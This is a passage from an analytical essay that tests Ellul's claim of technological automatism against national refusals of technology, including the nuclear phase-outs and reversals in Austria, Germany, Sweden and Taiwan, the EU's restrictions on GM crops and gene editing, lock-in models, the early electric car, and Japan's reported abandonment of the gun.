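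Sweden now plans up to ten new reactors by 2045. On 25 June 2026 the government decided to take a 60 per cent stake in Videberg Kraft, the company behind the Ringhals project (Regeringskansliet, *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige*, 2026). The four parties forming the next government after the September election have agreed to continue the plan, according to Cunnane's *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (2026). The Ringhals project still needs approval from the European Commission, which the outgoing government expected in late 2027. Sweden's past refusal has also made its return to nuclear power more expensive, because it must rebuild a network of suppliers that shrank during decades with little construction.

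### Why they changed their minds

Governments in all five countries give energy security as a reason, but for Taiwan it is a matter of survival. Nuclear power provided 19 per cent of its electricity in 2011, and fossil fuels have since replaced much of that. The government had planned for renewables to supply a fifth of electricity by 2025, but they supplied only 13 per cent that year. Gas supplied nearly 48 per cent, and a third of it came from Qatar, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán busca recuperar la energía nuclear ante auge de la IA* (2026). Liu (2026) reports in *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* that war in the Middle East raised fuel prices, and that by the end of August Taipower's gas bill was more than 2 billion US dollars higher than it would have been at prewar prices. An American war game cited in the Taiwanese legislature suggested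 that a Chinese blockade would exhaust the island's gas in ten days.

Demand from data centres has played a limited part in the return to nuclear power. It is prominent in Taiwan, where President Lai Ching-te has tied the restart to the AI industry's needs and the opposition also cites semiconductor makers. In Sweden the main argument has been about steel, mining and other industry, and in Switzerland about electric cars, heating and winter imports. Belgium began to retreat from its phase-out in 2022, before the boom in AI data centres.

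These reversals are ambiguous evidence for Ellul's prediction that political decisions to halt a technique eventually fail. Taiwan's return to nuclear power is also partly political, because its wish to withstand a blockade is as non-technical a reason as de Gaulle's wish for an independent France. Without a hostile neighbour, Taiwan might well have kept its reactors closed and paid for the gas.

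None of the five countries has yet restarted a permanently closed reactor or finished a new one. Even if Italy does so by 2034, its refusal will have lasted more than 40 years, probably longer than the closed plants would have run. Italy permanently gave up the electricity those plants would have produced, even if its refusal can be called a postponement of nuclear power in general.

### Austria or Germany?

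| Test | Austria | Italy | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Advantage | Passes | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| Deliberation | Passes | Passes, though voters answered narrower questions | Passes | Passes |
| Non-technical grounds | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Duration | In force since 1978 | Reversal under way | Complete only since 2023 | Reversal under way |
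| No substitution | Partly passes | Partly passes | Partly passes | Partly passes |

Every country found other ways to make electricity, so none fully passes the last test. Austria opened a coal-fired power station at Dürnrohr, close to Zwentendorf, in the 1980s, and used the transmission lines meant for the reactor. Refusing reactors at home is also a smaller sacrifice than doing without nuclear electricity altogether. StrettoWeb's *Nucleare, via libera definitivo del Senato* (2026) reports that the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, complained that her country buys nuclear electricity from its neighbours but cannot produce it. Austria also trades electricity with countries that have reactors.

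If Jarvis and colleagues are right, Germany's substitutes for nuclear power were clearly worse, at least in the early years. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for Austria, where rivers provide most of the electricity and a single reactor mattered less. Germany's decision was also arguably more considered, since it passed by a majority of more than six to one, while Austria's depended on a very small margin and partly on the chancellor's threat.

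Austria is nevertheless the stronger counterexample to automatism, because its refusal has lasted. German utilities built several reactors of the same design as Zwentendorf, and the last of them shut down permanently in 2011. If Austria had started Zwentendorf in 1978 and run it for 40 years, it would have closed in 2018. The refusal has therefore outlasted any advantage the plant could have offered, and no later government can turn it into a postponement. Supporters tried to lift the ban in parliament in 1985 but could not get the two-thirds majority they needed.

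Germany's case is stronger evidence than Austria's against Ellul's argument from sunk money and livelihoods. Austria's Zwentendorf plant had cost billions of schillings, but no region had come to depend on its electricity. Germany closed an industry that had employed thousands of people for decades, and the owners are now dismantling the plants. This assessment is provisional because Germany could still build new reactors. Its last three reactors began operating in 1988 and 1989 and might have run for 60 years, as Taiwan's law now permits. If Germany still has no nuclear power around 2050, it will be the better example on both counts.

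## Restrictions on genetically modified crops

Farmers in the European Union grow very few genetically modified crops, but the EU's livestock eat millions of tonnes of them a year. Italy does much the same with nuclear electricity, generating none but buying it from its neighbours. Europe's use of genetically modified crops makes it harder to say exactly what it has refused.

### Inserted genes and edited genes

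Breeders make a genetically modified (GM) crop by inserting a gene, usually from another species, into a plant's DNA. One common method uses a soil bacterium that naturally passes some of its DNA to plants. Researchers replace part of that DNA with the gene they want, let the bacterium infect plant cells, and grow whole plants from the cells that took up the gene.

Most GM crops have insect resistance, herbicide tolerance or both. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), another soil bacterium, and produce a protein that kills certain insects, such as caterpillars. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, often glyphosate, so a farmer can spray the whole field without harming the crop. *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (Brookes, 2026) finds that 58 per cent of the GM crops harvested in 2024 had both traits, 34 per cent had only herbicide tolerance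 and 8 per cent had only insect resistance.

Gene editing alters the plant's existing DNA at a chosen place. In CRISPR, the best-known method, a short piece of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, which can switch a gene off. The finished plant need not contain DNA from another species. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) repeat a popular comparison of CRISPR to a surgeon's scalpel and the older method to a blacksmith's hammer. The comparison fairly describes how precisely each method places a change, but even a small change can have a large effect on the plant.

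### The moratorium and the trade ruling

The EU approved a Bt maize called MON 810 for cultivation in 1998. From October that year it authorised no new GM crop for more than five years, though it never passed a law suspending approvals. Applications stalled because too few governments would vote for them. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new authorisations until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU adopted such rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in May 2004, starting with a sweetcorn for import.

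The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, which had caused "undue delay" in the EU's approval procedures. The panel also ruled against six member states that had banned EU-approved crops, because they had not based their bans on proper risk assessments. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe.

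The ruling hardly changed what European farmers grew. Canada and Argentina later settled with the EU, and the United States never imposed retaliatory tariffs. Ellul expected those who decline a technique to lose to those who use it, but in this case the users could not sell their seed to European farmers even after winning in court.

A 2015 EU law made refusal easier by letting each government forbid the cultivation of a GM crop on its territory even if the EU had approved it as safe. A government can cite land-use planning, farm policy or social and economic effects, but its reasons must not conflict with the EU's assessment of environmental risk. Nineteen of the 28 member states used the law for all or part of their territory. MON 810 is still the only GM crop that farmers grow commercially in the EU, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal.

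### What farmers gave up

The most widely cited estimate comes from *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014), which combined 147 studies of GM soybeans, maize and cotton, all based on farm surveys or field trials. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 per cent, reduced the quantity of pesticide by 37 per cent and raised farmers' profits by 68 per cent. Yields rose because pests and weeds did less damage, although the plants' potential yield was no higher.

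Profit rises by a much larger percentage than yield because revenue grows with yield while costs barely change. Suppose a farmer sells a crop for 1,000 euros after spending 700 on seed, sprays and other variable costs. If yield rises by 22 per cent and costs by 3 per cent, the average changes in the meta-analysis, revenue becomes 1,220 euros and costs become 721. Profit rises from 300 euros to 499, or by 66 per cent.

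These averages combine crops with very different results. Insect-resistant crops raised yields by 25 per cent and cut pesticide use by 42 per cent, while herbicide-tolerant crops raised yields by 9 per cent and did not reduce the quantity of pesticide. The benefits were also greater in developing countries, where pests do more damage. The yield gain there was 14 percentage points higher than in developed countries, and the profit gain was 60 points higher.

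European farmers would therefore have gained less than the headline figures suggest. The regression in the meta-analysis implies that insect-resistant crops raise yields in developed countries by about 18 per cent based on farm surveys in peer-reviewed journals, but only about 6 per cent based on those published elsewhere. Klümper and Qaim suspect that reports by campaign groups lower the second figure. Journals may also prefer striking results, although some of the journal articles Klümper and Qaim collected reported negative results. They found no sign that industry funding had inflated the results.

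Critics' more serious objection is that skilled farmers tend to adopt new seed first, so a study that compares them with their neighbours may credit the seed with gains that came from the farmer. *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops* (Subramanian, 2023) analysed data from cotton plots in one Indian district, using statistical methods meant to remove this bias. It found that in the second decade of Bt cotton, yields had stagnated and the seed had no effect on profits. Results from one district may not hold elsewhere, but they show that early gains may be a misleading guide to later ones.

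Later syntheses are more cautious about the benefits but do not overturn them. *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review by the US National Academies (2016), found that GM crops had reduced losses to insects, but that national yields of maize, cotton and soybeans had not grown noticeably faster after the crops were introduced. Noack, Engist and colleagues (2024) found mixed effects on biodiversity, deforestation and human health. In *National and Global Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, Hansen and Wingender (2023) used country-level data and concluded that bans on cultivation have limited the worldwide gain to a third of its potential. If so, the bans have prevented twice as much gain as GM crops have produced, and poor countries have borne the heaviest losses.

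Europe's loss is probably real but small. Brookes, an agricultural consultant, estimates that GM crops raise farm income by an average of 106 dollars per hectare worldwide. If European farmers planted them on 5 million hectares and gained as much, they would earn an extra 530 million dollars a year, roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of the value of the EU's farm output. This estimate leaves out crops that nobody developed because Europe would not grow them. Monsanto, the leading American producer of GM seed, shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat in 2004, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan.

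Romanian farmers grew herbicide-tolerant GM soybeans from 1999 to 2006 and gained about 45 dollars a hectare, according to Brookes. They had to stop when Romania joined the EU in 2007, because the EU had not approved the crop for cultivation. Ellul's argument from livelihoods implies that such a reversal is unlikely, though Romania gained far more from joining the EU than its farmers lost.

### Imported feed

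The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, mostly to feed pigs, poultry and cattle. Most comes from Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soybeans are GM. At a yield of about 3 tonnes per hectare, the EU's imports take up some 10 million hectares abroad, more than its own farmers plant with grain maize.

The EU approves genetically modified (GM) crops for food and feed after a safety assessment. Food made from them must carry a label, so most European supermarkets avoid selling it. But meat, milk and eggs from animals that ate GM feed need no label, so a shopper who would refuse GM cornflakes may buy pork from a pig raised on GM soya without knowing it.

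A society that refuses only to grow GM crops has rejected a way of farming, and it can have good reasons to stop there. Someone who fears that pollen will carry inserted genes into neighbouring fields can consistently accept imported soybean meal, which cannot grow. Someone who thinks GM food is unsafe to eat, or that companies should not own patents on seeds, cannot accept it so easily, because the imports pay for the farming they object to. Europe's position therefore fails as a refusal of GM crops in general, but it is much more convincing as a refusal to plant them.

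Ellul could cite the feed trade as evidence for automatism, since livestock farmers buy the cheapest suitable protein and hardly ask how it was produced. But he would still have to explain why governments forbid their own farmers to grow genetically modified crops, which many studies have found to be more profitable.

### Aubergines, rice and maize

India grows GM cotton but has blocked Bt brinjal, an insect-resistant GM aubergine developed by the Indian company Mahyco. The Indian regulator cleared the crop in October 2009, and the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, then held public hearings in seven cities. In February 2010 he imposed a moratorium until independent studies had established that the crop was safe, citing disagreement among scientists and the opposition of several state governments. The moratorium is still in force.

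Neighbouring Bangladesh, which let farmers plant Bt brinjal (aubergine) in 2014, provides an unusually good comparison with India. Akhter Ahmed and colleagues later ran a randomised trial there, which avoided the problem that better farmers adopt first. They found substantially higher yields and lower spending on pesticide. Indian farmers could probably have had similar gains. India also had a precedent in GM cotton, though cotton, unlike brinjal, is mainly a fibre crop. *Genetically Modified Crops and Food Security* (Qaim and Kouser, 2013) had found that GM cotton raised the incomes of Indian farm families and improved their diets.

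In the Philippines, judges stopped Golden Rice, a crop that the government wanted. The rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Many Filipino children lack the vitamin, and severe deficiency can cause blindness. Regulators approved the rice for commercial planting in 2021, and farmers began growing it. Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others petitioned the courts, citing the constitutional right to a healthy environment. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit until the developers could prove that the rice was safe. Philippine farmers have grown GM maize since 2003, so this was also a refusal of particular crops rather than of all GM crops.

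Mexico has the clearest cultural reason for its refusal, since farmers first domesticated maize there and still grow dozens of native varieties. In 2023 the government banned GM maize for tortillas and planned to phase it out as animal feed. The United States challenged this under the North American trade agreement, and in December 2024 a panel ruled that Mexico had not based the restrictions on science. Mexico dropped its restrictions on imports, but in March 2025 it amended its constitution to forbid the planting of GM maize, describing maize as part of the national identity. It still buys more than 20 million tonnes of maize a year, mostly GM maize from the United States. Like Europe, Mexico accepts GM imports but restricts planting. In Mexico's case, this is because the United States could enforce access to the market but had no comparable way to make farmers plant the seed.

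### Why governments refused

Consumer distrust is the most popular explanation for Europe's refusal. GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* reports that the businesses and associations suing the EU over gene editing say almost nobody grows GM crops in Europe because consumers and the market oppose them. GMWatch campaigns against GM crops, but the claim is plausible. The first GM foods reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef it had called safe. The new crops also offered shoppers little, because they mainly benefited farmers and seed companies.

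Distrust alone, however, would have made bans unnecessary, because farmers don't plant crops they can't sell. But farmers could have sold GM maize as animal feed, as Spanish farmers do, without anyone labelling the meat. Golden Rice also doesn't fit this explanation well, since it was meant to benefit the people who eat it.

Protecting farmers from foreign competition only partly explains the EU's restrictions. The moratorium kept out some American maize, which is why the United States complained, but the EU let in the GM soya that competes with European protein crops. Many farmers also want the new methods. ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed the looser rules on gene editing. Protection better explains the position of organic farmers, who sell food produced without genetic engineering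 and would have to pay to keep it separate. BIO AUSTRIA (2026), an association of organic farmers, acknowledges that the cost of staying GM-free depends heavily on the law.

Precaution could explain why countries that ban planting genetically modified crops still import them as feed, since nobody can reliably recall a gene once it has spread through pollen. But the trade panel found that national governments had no adequate risk assessments to support their bans, and the 2015 law allows them to refuse the crops without claiming any danger. Precaution was therefore only part of the motive.

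Trade mostly explains where the refusals stopped. Europe and Mexico needed more feed than they could grow, and both had trading partners willing to take them to a tribunal. Distrust probably started the European refusal, and the EU's voting rules helped it last, because governments opposed to GM crops only had to block a majority for approval.

### The new rules for gene-edited plants

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms. Plants whose genes breeders had altered at random with radiation or chemicals remained exempt, although those methods make many more unintended changes. The ruling extended the refusal to gene editing, which had hardly existed when the law was written.

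The EU largely reversed this on 17 June 2026, when it adopted a regulation that divides edited plants into two categories. As the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains, category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have arisen through conventional breeding. Once regulators confirm that a plant qualifies, breeders can sell it much like an ordinary variety, with a label on the seed but not on the food. Category 2 covers more complex changes and stays under the GM rules, which let governments ban cultivation. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

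According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, and the old law still covers edited plants until then. Slovakia announced in September that it would challenge the regulation (Teraz.sk, *Premiér*, 2026), and its case is now before the Court of Justice. Eight companies and four farm associations have brought their own case. Their lawyer, Gerd Winter, told taz in *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* that counting altered DNA letters is a misleading test because small changes can have large effects. He is right that small changes can have large effects, but so can the random mutations that the law has always exempted. In December, *The NGT Plant Protection Landscape* (2026), by the British patent attorneys Reddie & Grose, still described the regulation as in force.

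### How the refusals fare on the six tests

| Test | EU: planting GM crops | India: Bt brinjal | Philippines: Golden Rice | Mexico: planting GM maize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Advantage | Passes, but probably small | Probably passes | Uncertain | Probably passes |
| Deliberation | Passes, most clearly since 2015 | Passes | Passes, by a court | Passes |
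| Non-technical grounds | Passes since 2015, mixed before | Mixed | Mixed | Passes |
| Duration | In force, with exceptions, since 1998 | In force since 2010 | Only since 2024 | In the constitution since 2025 |
| No substitution | Partly passes | Partly passes | Partly passes | Partly passes |

India's refusal is the best example of a politician overruling technical advice, because the minister's own regulator had cleared the crop. But he asked for more evidence of safety, so better studies could end the moratorium without anyone changing their values. Golden Rice is the weakest case, since nobody has yet shown how much it would improve health in ordinary use, and Filipinos can also get vitamin A from supplements and other foods. Mexico's reasons for refusing are the least technical of the four, but its constitutional ban is too recent to be much evidence of how long a refusal can last.

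Europe's planting bans are the strongest evidence against automatism. Some governments have forbidden a profitable method for more than two decades. At first they had to claim that it was risky, but since 2015 the law has let them refuse on grounds other than safety. The early crops may also lose their advantage before the bans end. Brookes counts 62 weed species that now resist glyphosate, though he adds that farmers elsewhere still grow herbicide-tolerant crops and can buy newer versions.

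Gene editing does not replace the GM crops that Europe refused. The regulation excludes herbicide tolerance and the production of known insecticides from category 1, the lightly regulated group, and those two traits account for nearly the whole existing market for GM crops. Ellul would expect breeders who meet an obstacle to reach the same end by another route, but this exclusion blocks the obvious route. Category 1 plants will mostly have other traits. WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) mentions low-gluten wheat, drought-tolerant maize and disease-resistant potatoes. There is some overlap, because disease-resistant potatoes need less spraying, as Bt maize does.

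The new rules end the EU's refusal of gene editing for most edited plants. If the courts uphold them, the refusal will have delayed these plants by ten years, from the 2018 ruling to the summer of 2028. This is a defeat for people who objected to any engineering of plants in the laboratory, and they will find it hard to refuse the food individually because it won't be labelled. But governments that objected to the older GM crops can still keep those crops out of their fields.

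## Are technologies refused only when they are already inefficient?

Europe's farmers probably lost little by going without the early GM crops, and Congress gave up an airliner that the government's own reviewers doubted could compete. One might generalize from such cases that societies refuse only technologies that are already inefficient. If that is true, every refusal is really a technical judgement, and none is evidence against automatism.

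### Efficient for what, and for whom?

Efficiency compares what a method produces with what it uses up, so calculating it requires first deciding which outputs and inputs to count. Suppose one way of growing rice produces 8 tonnes per hectare with 200 hours of work, and another produces 6 tonnes with 50 hours. The first produces a third more per hectare, but the second produces three times as much per hour. A family with half a hectare and plenty of people to work it should choose the first, while an estate that has to hire its workers may well consider the second better, even if they agree on every measurement.

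Some of the costs may also fall on people other than the user. Suppose a method brings its user 100, costs the user 60 and harms others by 70. The user gains 40, but society as a whole loses 30. If the government bans the method, one can describe the ban as a refusal of efficiency or as a calculation of efficiency that includes the harm to others.

On the first description, efficiency means the balance of benefits and drawbacks for the user. The government has then refused a method that works, and automatism is false wherever such a ban holds. This description is closer to what Ellul wrote, since he had in mind results that technicians can measure, and he expected speed to take priority over roadside trees.

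On the second description, the ban is the efficient choice, and Ellul is right that people drop a method only when it proves less efficient on other counts. But this weakens his theory considerably, because the figure of 70 depends on human judgment. If the harm is noise, somebody has to decide what a night's sleep is worth, and the ban makes sense only if the total harm comes to more than 40. At 30, society would gain 10 from the method and the ban would be a mistake. People make the important choice when they value the harm, before the numbers reach the machine that Ellul thought could do the choosing.

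The wider description also wrongly implies that societies will drop any method that does more harm than good. American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923. Doctors warned of poisoning almost at once, but the government started to phase out the lead only in the 1970s. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead were several times the cost.

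### When opposition creates the cost

A government can end the use of the method in the example without banning it. If it charges the user a tax of 70, the user's costs rise to 130, the gain of 40 becomes a loss of 30, and the user gives it up. The accounts will show that the method was too expensive. A historian who reads only the accounts will call this a technical failure, although a parliament made the decisive choice when it set the tax.

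Opponents can make a technology more expensive even when nobody puts a price on its harm. Korzekwa traced the high cost of American reactors partly to a shortage of orders, but opponents can also raise the cost of a single project. Their protests and lawsuits delay it, regulators respond with new requirements, and the owner later cites the cost as the reason for abandoning it.

Delay alone raises the cost of a plant, because builders borrow to pay for it. Suppose a reactor takes five years to build and costs 1 billion euros a year, borrowed at 7 per cent. With interest, the owner owes 5.75 billion when it is finished. If a dispute over the licence then keeps it idle for five more years, the debt grows by 40 per cent, to about 8.1 billion.

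The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of a refusal. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely in an accident, and the plant never went into commercial operation. It cost more than 5 billion dollars. Opposition had added to that cost, but state regulators blamed part of it on mismanagement.

The order of events sometimes shows whether a technology was inefficient before people opposed it. The Stanford Research Institute found no economic case for the American supersonic airliner before Kennedy announced it in 1963. Shurcliff helped found his league against the sonic boom in 1967, so organised opposition cannot have caused that finding. American reactors are harder to judge because costs and opposition rose together in the 1970s. A stricter rule that prevents accidents also makes the owner pay for a risk that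 other people used to bear, so regulation is not simply a burden that opponents impose.

### How a worse method can win

Even a technology with no opponents may be expensive today only because few people adopted it. Many methods improve with use, as engineers learn from experience and suppliers multiply. Brian Arthur (1989) studied the consequences with a simple economic model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half favour A and half favour B. Each picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment, and every purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers.

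In an illustration of the model, A starts at 10 points and B at 8.5 for buyers who favour A. For buyers who favour B, B starts at 10 and A at 5.5. Each purchase adds one point to the technology bought. B is the better choice for society because its average starting value is 9.25, against 7.75 for A, and both improve at the same rate.

Suppose the third buyer favours B and the other six of the first seven favour A. Each follows their own taste, so A has six users and B has one. The eighth buyer favours B, but A is now worth 5.5 + 6 = 11.5 points to this buyer and B only 10 + 1 = 11. The eighth buyer therefore takes A, and so does everyone afterwards, a result economists call lock-in.

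A wins the market if it gets five users ahead, and B wins if it gets two ahead, because at that point even buyers who favour A choose B. The lead follows a random walk, so A, the worse technology, has a 2 in 7 chance (about 29 per cent) of taking the whole market.

This is awkward for Ellul because every buyer adopts the best method on offer, as automatism predicts, yet the result need not be "the one best way". Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that economists' belief that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions. Ellul's similar belief about technique needs the same qualification.

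The model also shows why the timing of a refusal matters. With a subsidy of just over half a point, the eighth buyer would have chosen B. After fifty more purchases of A, the next buyer would need a subsidy of more than 50 points. Likewise, a refusal may cost little at first but be expensive to reverse decades later, once the alternatives have improved.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis object that anyone who can see that B will be better has a chance to profit from it, so the worse method wins only if nobody who foresees this is able to act on it. They use another of Arthur's examples, in which the first user would get 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B becomes better for everyone once more than 30 people use it. They calculate that if there are eventually 100 users, an owner of B could afford to spend up to 2,090 on attracting early users, and an owner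 of A only 1,450.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute one of the most popular examples, the VHS video recorder. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online guide, cites VHS as an inferior technology that won. They argue that Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS still overtook it within months because its larger cassette could record for longer.

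Reactors are a better example of lock-in. Most power reactors, including the American design that France adopted, use light (ordinary) water. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, reports that light water dominates the market even though it is considered inferior to other technologies, and he attributes this largely to its early adoption and heavy development. The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, adapted a naval design, for which cheap electricity had hardly mattered.

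In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Liebowitz and Margolis expect this kind of investment by owners to correct mistakes, but here it went to the design with the richest backers. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, accepts Cowan's account and adds that gas-cooled reactors had seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

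The argument is weakest where it calls the American reactors "inferior". Nobody developed the rival designs on anything like the same scale, so the claim that they were better is a judgement about what they might have become. EDF may have been right in the 1960s that American reactors were cheaper, and Cowan may still be right that another type would have been cheaper with the same head start.

### The early electric car

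Maas blamed local taste for the decline of the early electric car, but Gietelink Oldenziel doubted this. The argument for taste is that makers advertised electric cars to women for short trips in town, because the cars were quiet and needed no hand crank, and men came to look down on them. But the batteries were also heavy and stored little energy, which could explain the decline without taste.

In Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*, the economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen give a third explanation, that electric cars lost to petrol because there were too few places to charge them. In 1900 only 20 per cent of the cars produced in America ran on petrol, and the rest were electric or steam. Using data on more than 36,000 models from 1895 to 1942, they found that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance.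 In the 1910s electric cars could travel about 90 miles on a charge. But most households still had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s, long after carmakers had settled on petrol.

The historians then simulated an America whose grids had spread 15 or 20 years earlier, and found that this would have been enough to tip the balance towards electric cars, especially in cities. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, puts electric cars' possible market share at 68 to 79 per cent if the grid had come 20 years earlier. These are counterfactual estimates. A car's range also doesn't measure how well it climbed hills or coped with country roads.

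Late grids may explain why electric cars lost, but not why petrol won, because steam cars needed neither a grid nor a large battery and lost too. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, suggests that petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars available. He cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam engine for cars could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel.

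Taste and battery performance are hard to separate even in principle. A range of 90 miles was ample for a doctor who drove 30 miles a day around town, but far too little for a family that wanted to tour the countryside. The family rejected the electric car because its battery could not take them as far as they wanted to go, and that decision can't be divided into a share due to taste and a share due to the battery.

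The same difficulty appears in *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022), which examined car sales and charging stations in 422 Norwegian municipalities between 2010 and 2017. The results are consistent with chargers and sales encouraging each other, but also with "range anxiety", a fear of running out of charge that depends on the driver as well as the battery. The study treats this fear as a bias.

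No public body decided against the electric car, so its decline fails the test of deliberation and does not count as a refusal. But historians with data on 36,000 models still disagree about why buyers turned away from it, so a refused technology's present price is not enough evidence to say confidently that it was simply inefficient.

### Where the cases fall

| Case | Measured advantage when refused | Stated grounds | Already inefficient? |
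|---|---|---|---|
| American SST, 1971 | None, on the 1969 reviews | Cost, noise, environment | Probably |
| Supersonic flight over land, 1973 | Hours saved, but overall gain unmeasured | Sonic booms | Unknown |
| Concorde, 2003 | None, on the airlines' figures | Fewer passengers, dearer maintenance | Yes |
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Not measured, but the plant was already built | Earthquakes, radiation, waste | Probably not |
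| German reactors, 2011 | Large | Risk of a catastrophe | No |
| EU planting of GM crops | Higher profits, probably modest in Europe | Risk at first, wider grounds since 2015 | No |

The claim fits Concorde and probably fits the American airliner. It fails for the EU's planting bans if one counts only the farmer's own costs and yields, though someone who also counts harm to others can dispute that. Germany's nuclear phase-out is evidence against the claim on either method. Jarvis and colleagues attributed most of its cost to deaths from air pollution, so including harm to others makes the refusal look less efficient.

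One can always rescue the claim that only inefficient technologies are refused by counting the public's dread of an accident as a cost and valuing it highly enough. Liebowitz and Margolis come close to this when they argue that keeping an inferior technology is not inefficient if switching would cost more than it gained. Their reasoning is sensible for someone deciding what to do now, but when applied to history it excuses nearly any past choice of technology.

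The claim is therefore false if we decide what the technology is for and which drawbacks count before looking at the cases. If we can add drawbacks afterwards to cover whatever the refusers cared about, the claim becomes true by definition and gives Ellul no support. Societies may well refuse technologies more readily when they have little to lose by it. Most of the cases in the table fit this weaker claim and Germany does not, but six well-known cases are too few to establish it.

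## Did only pre-modern societies restrain technique?

All those cases are modern, but people who believe that societies can control technology often cite seventeenth-century Japan, whose rulers supposedly gave up the gun. Ellul believed that people could choose among techniques or do without them before the eighteenth century, but that they have since lost this freedom. If he is right, an early refusal is no evidence against automatism, however long it lasted.

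### How Ellul describes the earlier world

In 1954 Ellul argued that earlier societies used technique in only a few areas of life, chiefly production, war, hunting and magic. They had few tools and made up for it with skill. Methods stayed local because each was tied to the rest of a culture, and they changed slowly. The water mill, for example, took centuries to come into general use. Craftsmen also cared about beauty. Sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers carried a great sword in at least nine forms, which Ellul attributes to the smiths' habits and tastes.

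A society could therefore devote itself to conquest or to contemplation, and an individual could leave. Ellul's example is the Roman who went off to live as a hermit. He exaggerates when he adds that Roman law was powerless against anyone determined to avoid military service. The Roman biographer Suetonius reports that the emperor Augustus sold a man into slavery for cutting off his sons' thumbs to keep them out of the army.

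Ellul thought this world ended when five conditions came together in the eighteenth century. Europeans had accumulated centuries of technical experience, the population was growing, and the economy was stable enough for research but flexible enough to absorb inventions. People had also begun to pursue technique deliberately. The fifth condition, and in his view possibly the most decisive, was that society had become "plastic". It had lost its religious and social taboos, and the strong groups, such as guilds, that had stood between the individual and the state. He admitted that he could not explain the burst of invention itself, but the conditions give him a reason other than convenience for treating earlier cases differently.

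### Perrin's account of Japan

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made Japan the standard example of a refused technology in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). *A Giant Step Back* (Watt, 1979), a review of the book, summarises the story. In 1543 two Portuguese sailors arrived with the first firearms seen in Japan, and a local lord bought them. Japan was in a long civil war. By 1575 one army could bring 10,000 gunners to a battle, and in the 1590s the Japanese landed 40,000 in Korea. Perrin believed that by then Japan had probably overtaken every European country in the number and quality of its guns and in skill at using them, though not in artillery.

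He says the Japanese began to give up guns in 1603, when the Tokugawa family established the shogunate, the military government that ruled until 1867. He attributes this mainly to the samurai, hereditary warriors who had spent their careers mastering the sword and hated facing peasants who could learn to shoot quickly. He also mentions the beauty of swordsmanship, a reaction against foreign ideas and the difficulty of invading the islands. In his account, the government took control of gun manufacture and allowed very few guns, though Kirkus Reviews noted in 1979 that it never formally outlawed them.

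Perrin concluded that people can control technology, and rejected the view that they will inevitably use whatever they learn to make. Watt was not convinced, because Japan was a feudal country that had closed itself to foreigners and was enjoying a long peace.

Ellul claimed that techniques hardly ever passed from one civilization to another before the eighteenth century, but Japanese smiths were copying the foreign gun within two years of its arrival. Lords fighting for survival adopted it about as automatically as Ellul thought only modern people would.

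### What the historians found in the villages

Historians of Japan have rejected most of the rest. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reviews research by Japanese scholars since the 1980s and finds that people in every class kept guns. A 1588 decree ordered farmers to hand over all their weapons, but officials enforced it mainly against swords, to distinguish warriors from everyone else. In 1633 one lord even made villagers carry short swords and fined those who did not.

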